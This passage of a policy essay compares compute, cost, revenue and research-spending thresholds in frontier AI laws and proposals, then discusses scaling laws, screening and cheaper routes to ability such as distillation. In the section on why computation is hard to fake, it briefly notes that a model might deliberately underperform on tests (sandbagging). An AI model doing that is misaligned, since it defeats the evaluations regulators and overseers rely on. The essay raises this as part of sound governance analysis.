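The EU set its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10^23 FLOP. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's list of notable models had three above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates and some are probably wrong, but the lower threshold clearly covers several times as many models. The AI Office can also move a smaller model into the upper group, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding the heavier duties by stopping just below the threshold. *The California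 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the factors the office may consider, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, the estimated cost and the energy used.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, would have applied earliest in a model's life. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. This was close to a permission rule, except that the developer, not an official, would have judged the risk first.

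SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At first, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $140 million, so the compute threshold would have decided most cases. If prices kept falling at their past rate, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the dollar threshold would decide from then on. The bill let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen with inflation, as Inside Global Tech pointed out. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP because smaller models had become dangerous, a model that cost $14 million to train would still have been exempt.

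The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt a covered model. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the dollar cost. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone above that threshold, including a company that has only started a run and intends to reach it. Frontier developers must publish a short description of each new model, but it covers things like supported languages and intended uses, so officials won't learn much from it. They also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They have 15 days to report a critical safety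 incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in immediate danger.

The substantial duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments with each release. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. This last duty may be the most important in the act for superintelligence, because a company that is automating its own research might keep its strongest model to itself.

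SB 53's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large companies. Employees of a smaller frontier developer can sue if the company punishes them for raising concerns, but the act provides no fine if the company fails to report.

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if it cost more than $5 million, a clause CSIS thinks was prompted by DeepSeek's cheap models. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a newcomer with one $6 million distilled model would have been exempt. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, at average US cloud prices,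 and left out experiments and failed attempts. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original text and adopts California's definitions. It drops the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also lowers the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and as in California only large developers pay them. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A large developer without a current registration may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but registering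 mainly requires it to name its owners and contacts rather than prove that a model is safe.

The Illinois law is so similar to those in the other two states that the three have in effect set a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company complies and how good its internal controls are, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. The public framework also becomes compulsory in 2028, while disclosure and whistleblower duties start in 2027.

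Michigan's HB 4668 has no compute threshold. It covers developers that spend at least $100 million within a year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. CSIS describes both sums as computing costs and suggests that the yearly total may be meant to count the hundreds of experiments behind a cheap final training run. If so, the bill's trigger is close to a research-spending threshold, although it does not count salaries.

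Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Both tiers of the draft have a revenue threshold, so a frontier developer with $50 million or less in revenue has no reporting or audit duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). The draft would override state laws on model development for three years, and its own transparency and audit rules would expire after the same period. Many observers doubted that it would get out of committee.

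Only one of these proposals explicitly counts research spending. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only AI revenue counts, so a carmaker with one large model wouldn't qualify through its car sales. Anthropic itself would easily meet these thresholds. Covered developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The framework also sets out ways for a government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall, and says it may then make sense to use a trigger based on the capabilities a model shows in tests.

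### Why lawmakers moved away from dollar cost

Some of the reasons for counting computation instead of cost are practical. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommend considering how early a developer can know the number a threshold uses, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Cost is hard to measure. SB 1047 would have required developers to estimate what a run would cost at average cloud prices, even if they owned the chips, and honest estimates for the same run can differ several times over. Counting operations avoids disputes about prices, and developers often estimate the number of operations before training anyway to plan their budgets.

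Computation is not much easier for an outsider to check, since doing so may require monitoring the company's chips. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they weren't. Revenue is easier to check because accountants already audit it. A company also knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training runs.

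But the same experts advised against using company size. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet quoted their warning in a letter that appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A size threshold could overlook small companies with risky models, such as DeepSeek, and bring in large firms from other industries that were only trying AI out. The legislature used revenue anyway, but only for companies with a model above 10^26 FLOP. That condition makes the law less likely to bring in firms that are only trying AI out, but it can still overlook small companies with risky models.

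The committee justifies the two tiers by ability to pay, with stricter duties for companies with more resources. That explains why there is a revenue threshold, but not why it is $500 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million. The committee lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

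New York's change had a similar history. The technology industry applied pressure, the sponsors wanted stronger rules, and the resulting law closely follows California's, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. CSIS suggests that the distillation clause is missing because legislators probably realised it would not cover small, powerful models made by other methods. That may have contributed, but much of the new text is California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so a wish for matching laws probably explains more of the omission.

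Start-ups gained most from these changes. A company with little revenue and one training run above 10^26 FLOP would have had every duty in SB 1047 and in the first version of the RAISE Act, but now has only the light duties. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained from the higher revenue threshold. The biggest developers still have the heaviest duties, but they avoided the ban on risky releases and the larger fines. A $1 million fine is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026.

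Dropping the dollar test made SB 53 broader than SB 1047 in one respect. A company whose training run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million would have been exempt under SB 1047, but it is a frontier developer under SB 53. The number of such companies will grow as computing prices fall.

The trade groups wanted SB 53 to focus on "model risk, not developer size". Many of their members are established companies, which would benefit from rules that also applied to smaller rivals. Anthropic, which supported the bill, praised its exemptions for smaller companies and said it would create a level playing field among the larger ones.

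### Three invented developers

The examples below show the effect of each rule. Their costs are based on $2 a chip-hour, and all the other figures are invented.

| | Rich company | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP, to adapt an open model of 2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of that run | $84 million | $210 million | $140,000 |
| Research spending on AI in a year | $3 billion | $300 million | $5 million |
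| Revenue | $20 billion | $20 million | $2 billion, mostly from fees and a hospital |

The rich company hasn't used distillation, and most of its research spending goes on computing. All three operate wherever the rule applies.

| Rule | Rich company | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | No | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Light duties at most |
| SB 1047 | No | Yes | No |
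| RAISE Act, first version | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | No | Light duties | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act | Only if its model counts as a frontier model | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No |

The rich company spends ten times as much on research as the start-up, yet it has no duties in California or New York. If superintelligence comes out of a big research programme and not one giant run, those laws use the wrong measure. The company could quickly become subject to SB 53 by improving an old model, without starting a large new one, because the law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. If the company gives its model another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reasoning training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold, and since its revenue is far above $500 million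 it takes on the full set of duties.

The start-up has the largest training run of the three. SB 1047 would have required a safety plan before the run began, while Anthropic's framework would exempt the start-up because its revenue and research budget are both too small. The exemption makes sense as a way to protect newcomers from paperwork, but it is hard to defend if the worry is what a model of that size might do, since having few customers would not make a weapon designed with the model's help any less dangerous.

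A test based on revenue alone would cover the university because of its income from fees and its hospital, which shows why nobody uses one. SB 53 is harder to apply to the university than the table suggests. The act adds the compute used to adapt a model to the compute used in the original training run, so the university's version of the open model may well count as a frontier model. On the natural reading, the university is still not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The trade groups found the wording too vague and asked legislators to clarify who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified. New York avoids the question by exempting academic research at the state's own accredited universities.

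### How California reviews its definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review three of the act's definitions every year and to deliver its first report by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to change "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" so that it applies to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" so that it applies to companies with ample resources. It collected public comments for the first review until the end of May 2026.

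It has to take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, matching a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the act
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can check

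The last three closely follow the tests that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, and no trigger passes all of them. A developer can estimate its computation in advance, but outsiders have trouble checking it. Revenue is simple, available early and open to checking, but it provides no information about the model. A capability trigger relies on evaluations that outsiders can repeat, but only once a model exists, which is too late for any duty that should begin before training. A research budget exists before the training run, and listed companies have to publish something close to it, but private companies don't. The law would also have to define AI research.

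The criteria are also mostly about administration. The department must keep up with the scientific literature, but the three definitions are meant to cover advanced models and well-resourced companies, and a model can be dangerous even if it isn't advanced and its developer isn't well-resourced. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The committee's analysis says the department may go beyond computation and revenue and recommend criteria based on what models can do.

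The department can only recommend new thresholds, and changing them takes an act of the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power in the same amendments that raised the revenue threshold. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. On the same timetable, a recommendation made in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Anthropic's spending on computing has recently been growing about fourfold a year, so it could quadruple in that time.

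## The case for spending as a first filter

Premise 4, that spending identifies the companies that might build superintelligence, is strongest when it claims only that spending can pick out the developers and models that deserve a closer look, as a cheap blood test picks out patients for a scan. Spending doesn't have to reveal which models are dangerous. Whether it can work as a first filter depends on how closely a model's abilities track the amount of computation used to train it.

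### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that relates the computation used in training to the model's loss, its error in predicting text. More training can remove only part of this error, and in a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computation cuts that part by about the same fraction. If the fraction were 20%, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would leave 80% of the removable error, and going to 10^26 would leave 64%. The improvement is steady enough that a developer can predict the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

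The prediction depends on the developer increasing the size of the model and the amount of data in the right proportion, and data may run short. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, cites an estimate that language models will have used all public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032. A scaling law is also only a pattern in past results, so it may not hold for a training run ten times larger than any before it.

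Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but particular abilities don't appear at predictable points. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training computation reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the score jumped well above chance. It kept rising with more computation. Other abilities have appeared just as suddenly at different amounts of computation. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of these the largest models improved again.

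Some researchers think the jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% reliability per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The model has improved gradually, but its score on the whole task appears to jump. This explanation is probably right for many of the jumps, but it doesn't help a regulator much. The score on the whole task is the one that matters, because a cyberattack does its damage only if the whole attack works.

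A government that knows the size of a planned training run can therefore estimate the model's loss, but not whether the model could help someone design a virus. Loss can mislead even as a measure of general ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than comparable models but be nearly as useful.

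According to Heim and Koessler, computation correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, though none of these correlations is perfect. In the simplest statistical model, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. With invented values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation between computation and risk is 0.53. That is far too weak to show that any one AI model is dangerous, but it would help in deciding which of several hundred to examine first.

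Reasoning models have weakened the link between training computation and ability, since they gain ability by thinking longer when they answer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, replied that the link still holds, because when two models get the same amount of computation for thinking, the one with more training computation tends to do better.

### Why a crude measure can come first

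Heim and Koessler concede that computation is a very crude guide to risk, but they argue that a first filter also needs practical qualities that more accurate measures lack.

A developer can estimate the computation before a training run begins, so duties can start with training. This timing matters most for security, because nobody can take back a stolen model. The number of users, another measure that lawmakers have considered, is available only after release.

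Outsiders can also check computation without learning trade secrets. A cloud company bills its customers by the chip-hour, so it can confirm how much computation a developer used without seeing the model's design or data. An outsider checking a claim about a model's abilities needs access to the model and may have to repeat the tests. This advantage is smaller when a developer owns its data centres, because no cloud company has a separate record of the computation used.

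Finally, computation is hard to fake. With a given training method, a developer that uses less computation gets a weaker model, so staying below the threshold by using less also reduces the danger. Test results are easier to manipulate. A developer can choose lenient tests or train a model to do badly on the ones that count, and a model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can still evade a compute threshold in some ways, such as splitting a run among contractors or moving it to another country. Better training methods also let them reach the same ability with less computation, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress that regulators have to address by updating the threshold.

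A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A spending trigger doesn't create this incentive, because test results don't change how much a company has spent.

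For these reasons Heim and Koessler would use computation to determine who must report and run tests, and the test results to determine which restrictions follow. The EU already regulates online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, even though reaching that number doesn't itself make it harmful. The EU AI Act also presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but lets the developer present evidence that it doesn't. Critics such as the researcher Sara Hooker doubt that computation tracks risk closely enough even to serve as a first filter.

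### What computation could mean in court

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats computation as a filter, and adds that it could matter in court even where no statute mentions a threshold. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that knew what scaling laws predict and used ten times as much computation as before would have trouble claiming that it did not expect a more capable model. If the developer had also publicly promised to strengthen its security as its models became more capable, a court might use computation as one sign of how much security the promise required.

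The article offers these as possibilities and cites no court judgment that relies on computation. The argument also has a weakness. An injured person usually has to show that the kind of harm they suffered was foreseeable. Scaling laws make it foreseeable that a larger model will be more capable in general, but they don't predict a jump in one particular ability.

The legal writers are more useful on how to keep a threshold up to date. Congress could let an agency change the threshold immediately and collect public comments afterwards. It could also set a fixed interval for reviews, since US federal agencies told researchers they were more likely to review a rule when they had a clear deadline. Legislators often refuse to delegate this power because they fear an agency will stretch it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a clause that limits future updates to, for example, "the most advanced models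 to date in at least one domain" or models that substantially increase a named risk. An agency could then update the threshold as the technology changes without extending a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots.

### A screening example

A filter can miss a dangerous model, or it can flag a harmless one and burden its developer needlessly. Suppose developers release 100 general-purpose models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous, which only thorough testing would show. If a compute threshold flags 15 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, it misses 2 dangerous models and flags 7 harmless ones.

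Fifteen models drawn at random would on average have included 1.5 dangerous ones. The threshold therefore finds about five times as many dangerous models as chance would, even though nearly half of the models it flags are harmless. The table shows what happens when the government moves the threshold, assuming thorough testing costs $2 million per model. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Models flagged | Dangerous models caught | Misses | Harmless models flagged | Cost of testing |
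|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | $10 million |
| Original | 15 | 8 | 2 | 7 | $30 million |
| Low | 40 | 9 | 1 | 31 | $80 million |
| Very low | 85 | 10 | 0 | 75 | $170 million |

Each additional dangerous model costs more to catch than the last. Moving from the original threshold to the low one catches one more, but requires testing 25 more models for $50 million. Moving to the very low threshold catches the last one, but requires testing another 45 models for $90 million. If a dangerous model could cause $1 billion in damage and testing would prevent it, the very low threshold is still well worth the cost.

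Stricter duties would make a lower threshold more expensive. If a permission rule delayed every flagged model at a cost of $100 million each, the last catch would cost $4.5 billion. A lower threshold would also burden companies that spend less on training. A $2 million test is negligible for a company that spends billions, but it would more than double the cost of a model of 10^24 FLOP, which takes about $1.4 million to train at $2 a chip-hour. And a government office with only enough experts to read 15 reports properly would have to skim them if it received 85.

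Tests make mistakes too, so filtering models first makes a failed test stronger evidence of danger. Suppose 90% of dangerous models fail a test, but so do 10% of harmless ones. If the government tests all 100 models, 9 dangerous ones and 9 harmless ones fail, so half of the failures are false alarms. If it tests only the 15 that the original threshold flagged, it can expect about 7 dangerous models and fewer than one harmless model to fail. The government misses about two more dangerous models this way, but a model that fails is very probably dangerous, which makes a restriction much easier to defend.

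Nobody can fill in this table with real numbers, because the number of dangerous models is unknown at every level. Outsiders can estimate how many models a threshold would flag. For example, more than 200 models were above 10^23 FLOP when the Institute for Law and AI's article appeared. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), an Oxford study that consulted experts, begins by noting that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

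The misses may also tend to be specialised models, a pattern the table does not show. Specialised models for biology need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose ones, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold for general models will miss nearly all of them. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, it produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works. Scaling laws for such models are poorly understood, and so many laboratories can afford the computation that a threshold rules out few of them.

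How low to set the threshold depends above all on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous system. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains a proposal to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. At $2 a chip-hour, monitoring would begin with runs that cost about $14,000. The institute argues that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and that almost any number of needless flags is worth accepting if a single miss could mean losing control of a superintelligence. But the proposal bans runs above 10^24 FLOP without giving developers a chance to show that their models are harmless. Heim and Koessler instead advise higher thresholds for stricter rules. To side with MIRI, a government would have to believe that the second-stage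 tests can't be trusted or would come too late.

### Regulating the developer

The example so far applies a threshold to each model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, would apply one to each company. In their sample wording, the law would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable AI counts towards the total. They call the wording illustrative and say lawmakers could choose another sum or count only spending on computing.

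Supporters' main reason for using spending as a first filter is that the size of the largest training run can be a poor guide to what a company is able to build. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to experiments, which is how a company finds new methods. OpenAI's o1 reached a new level of capability through reasoning training, when many people had expected that to require a much larger model. Its small version, o1-mini, was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, yet it could beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. A threshold on OpenAI's research budget would have covered both models without anyone having to foresee how they would work.

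The difference grows if AI takes over AI research. A company on that path would spend heavily on running AI researchers and their experiments, and neither expense necessarily counts toward the training total of any released model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the compute threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. If a law counts computation per model, lawmakers have to decide whether the successor and its own successors inherit the original model's status, a question they can avoid by counting the company's spending instead.

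Some dangers arise from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might run dozens of small models together as a single system that can do more than any of them alone. Duties on the company can cover all of these dangers. They also avoid disputes over when an altered model counts as new, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or using.

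Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise banks, rather than approving each product as they do with drugs, because a bank's actions can make its products risky overnight. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison suits a company that runs its models on its own servers and changes them often. It suits openly released models less well, because supervising the developer does little to control what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

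A company could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Disputes about which engineers count as AI researchers are harder to settle, but they matter only for companies near the threshold. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, so no plausible accounting would have brought it under $1 billion.

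The more serious objection is that a research-spending threshold misses dangerous models from small companies. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, had research computing budgets far below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for a world in which models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They argue only that the leading companies would need special attention even then.

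Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds for developers, because they thought the special challenges come from the models themselves, whoever made them. A model that helps people build weapons is equally dangerous whether a large company or a start-up trained it, so the threshold for that danger should apply to the model. But the danger of losing control of an automated research programme comes from everything a company does with its chips, staff and models. For superintelligence, the research budget is therefore probably the better first filter, with a compute threshold beside it to catch a newcomer that spends most of its money on one very large training run.

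### Who carries the burden

Supporters of thresholds say the thresholds protect small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, makes this argument at the greatest length. Without a threshold, a law based on what models can do, which critics prefer, would have to require tests for dangerous abilities on every new model, and only the largest companies could afford them. With a threshold just above the models already known to be safe, a handful of rich companies do the testing. If their new models prove harmless, the government raises the threshold, and companies that later build similar models never have to test them.

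In the screening example, this is the difference between 15 tests and 100. The argument is convincing against a law that requires thorough tests of every model, but a government could start with a short, cheap test for all models and reserve the thorough one for those with worrying scores. Heim and Koessler object that easy tests are easy to game. The defence also assumes that the threshold rises over time. It may have to fall if cheaper methods bring dangerous abilities to smaller models, a problem Transformer explicitly leaves aside.

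In 2026 the dispute shifted to where to set the threshold. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the leading models were at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and that rich laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

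Sacks would be right about a law whose only condition was a compute threshold. If its duties cost $10 million a year, a start-up that trained one model of 10^25 FLOP for $14 million would have to spend another 71% of its training cost on compliance. For a company that had just passed $1 billion in research spending, the same duties would take 1% of the research budget. Anthropic's published framework has a second condition, based on AI revenue or research spending, which the start-up would not meet. As long as a bill keeps that condition, its compute threshold can be quite low without hurting small companies.

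The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would rather base the threshold on revenue than on spending. In a16z's *what counts as an ai startup*, one of its investors and its head of AI policy argue that thresholds for computation and training cost no longer separate small developers from large ones. They have a point, since a small company can now afford a training run that only the largest companies could pay for a few years ago. But a16z makes its money by funding start-ups, and a revenue test would exempt a start-up that had raised billions but not yet sold anything.

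Even a well-placed threshold may protect small companies only while they stay small. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* describes the area above the threshold as a "permissioned frontier", where established companies already have the safety departments the law requires and a challenger must build one before it can compete. This is a real cost to the challenger, but at 1% of a research budget it is unlikely to decide who wins. The burden would matter much more under a rule that required permission, because a challenger with one model can't go months without sales, while an established company can keep selling its earlier models.

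Another reply is that the debate has used up effort that should have gone into technical standards for release, which would specify the tests a model must take, who runs them, and what result is good enough. There have been many frameworks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its federal blueprint one day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside the draft of the Great American AI Act. Yet in August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", which means a developer in that position doesn't know what it has to show.

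This is a fair criticism of the order in which governments have worked. Heim and Koessler's filter is useful only if a good second stage follows, and without agreed tests there is no reliable way to clear the 7 harmless models in the example. But the filter would still be needed once standards existed, because somebody has to decide which models must meet them. ARI's own plan would hold the safety framework of "every covered developer" to federal minimum standards, so a law based on it would first have to define a covered developer.

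## How dangerous abilities can arrive at lower cost

A filter on spending catches a dangerous model only if somebody spent a lot to build it. This is more likely for new abilities than for old ones, because smaller companies can often afford within a few years what only the richest can afford now. Developers can reach the same abilities with less training spending by finding better training methods and data, training on the outputs of stronger models, building on models others have paid for, and letting finished models work on a problem for longer. A rule on training spending works better against some of these methods than others.

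### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given ability was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a tenth as much in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), or 10^25 FLOP by early 2029.

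Some estimates are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) implies a rate of about 2.2× per year for models trained with 10^23 FLOP. Others are much higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) now guesses 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though its author's overall guess was 20×.

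| Yearly fall in computation | Source | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 | Needed after two years | Cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.9 years | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $28 million |
| 3-fold | Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $15 million |
| 10-fold | Ho, 2026 | 1 year | 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | $39,000 |

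All four cases start from a run that costs $140 million today, and the last column assumes constant chip prices. If chips also keep getting cheaper at their past rate, the threefold case costs about $8 million after two years instead of $15 million. In 2024 CNAS combined the two trends and forecast that the cost of a given ability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

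The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and tests go out of date quickly. One common method is to measure how fast the least training compute used by any model to reach a given score falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that this method can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar scores and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year, but the difference may only mean that xAI had used its chips inefficiently.

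Small developers save less computation than large ones when both adopt the same algorithmic improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The modern Transformer needed about 6 times less computation at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of that saving comes from two changes that help more at larger scale: the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data.

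This is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate by spending, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. The experiments also didn't measure improvements in data. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Small developers can benefit from good data too, if they can buy or copy it.

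### Distillation, and what DeepSeek's figures left out

Distillation is one way of copying it, since the stronger model's answers become the cheaper model's training data. DeepSeek showed how much ability survives by training existing Qwen models of several sizes on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, gives the scores:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Standard mathematics problems | Graduate-level science |
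|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion parameters in use per token) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's skill on standard problems but loses more than half of it on the harder tests. From this and similar evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computation needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It can save much more if the developer wants only one narrow ability. This makes a threshold less effective, because someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a model with broad abilities.

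The training itself costs very little. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $1,100. That excludes the cost of training R1 and the original Qwen model, and of generating the text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

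Distillation still needs a teacher model, so another developer has to pay for that expensive model first. That developer can also keep its best model private, and then rivals can't copy it.

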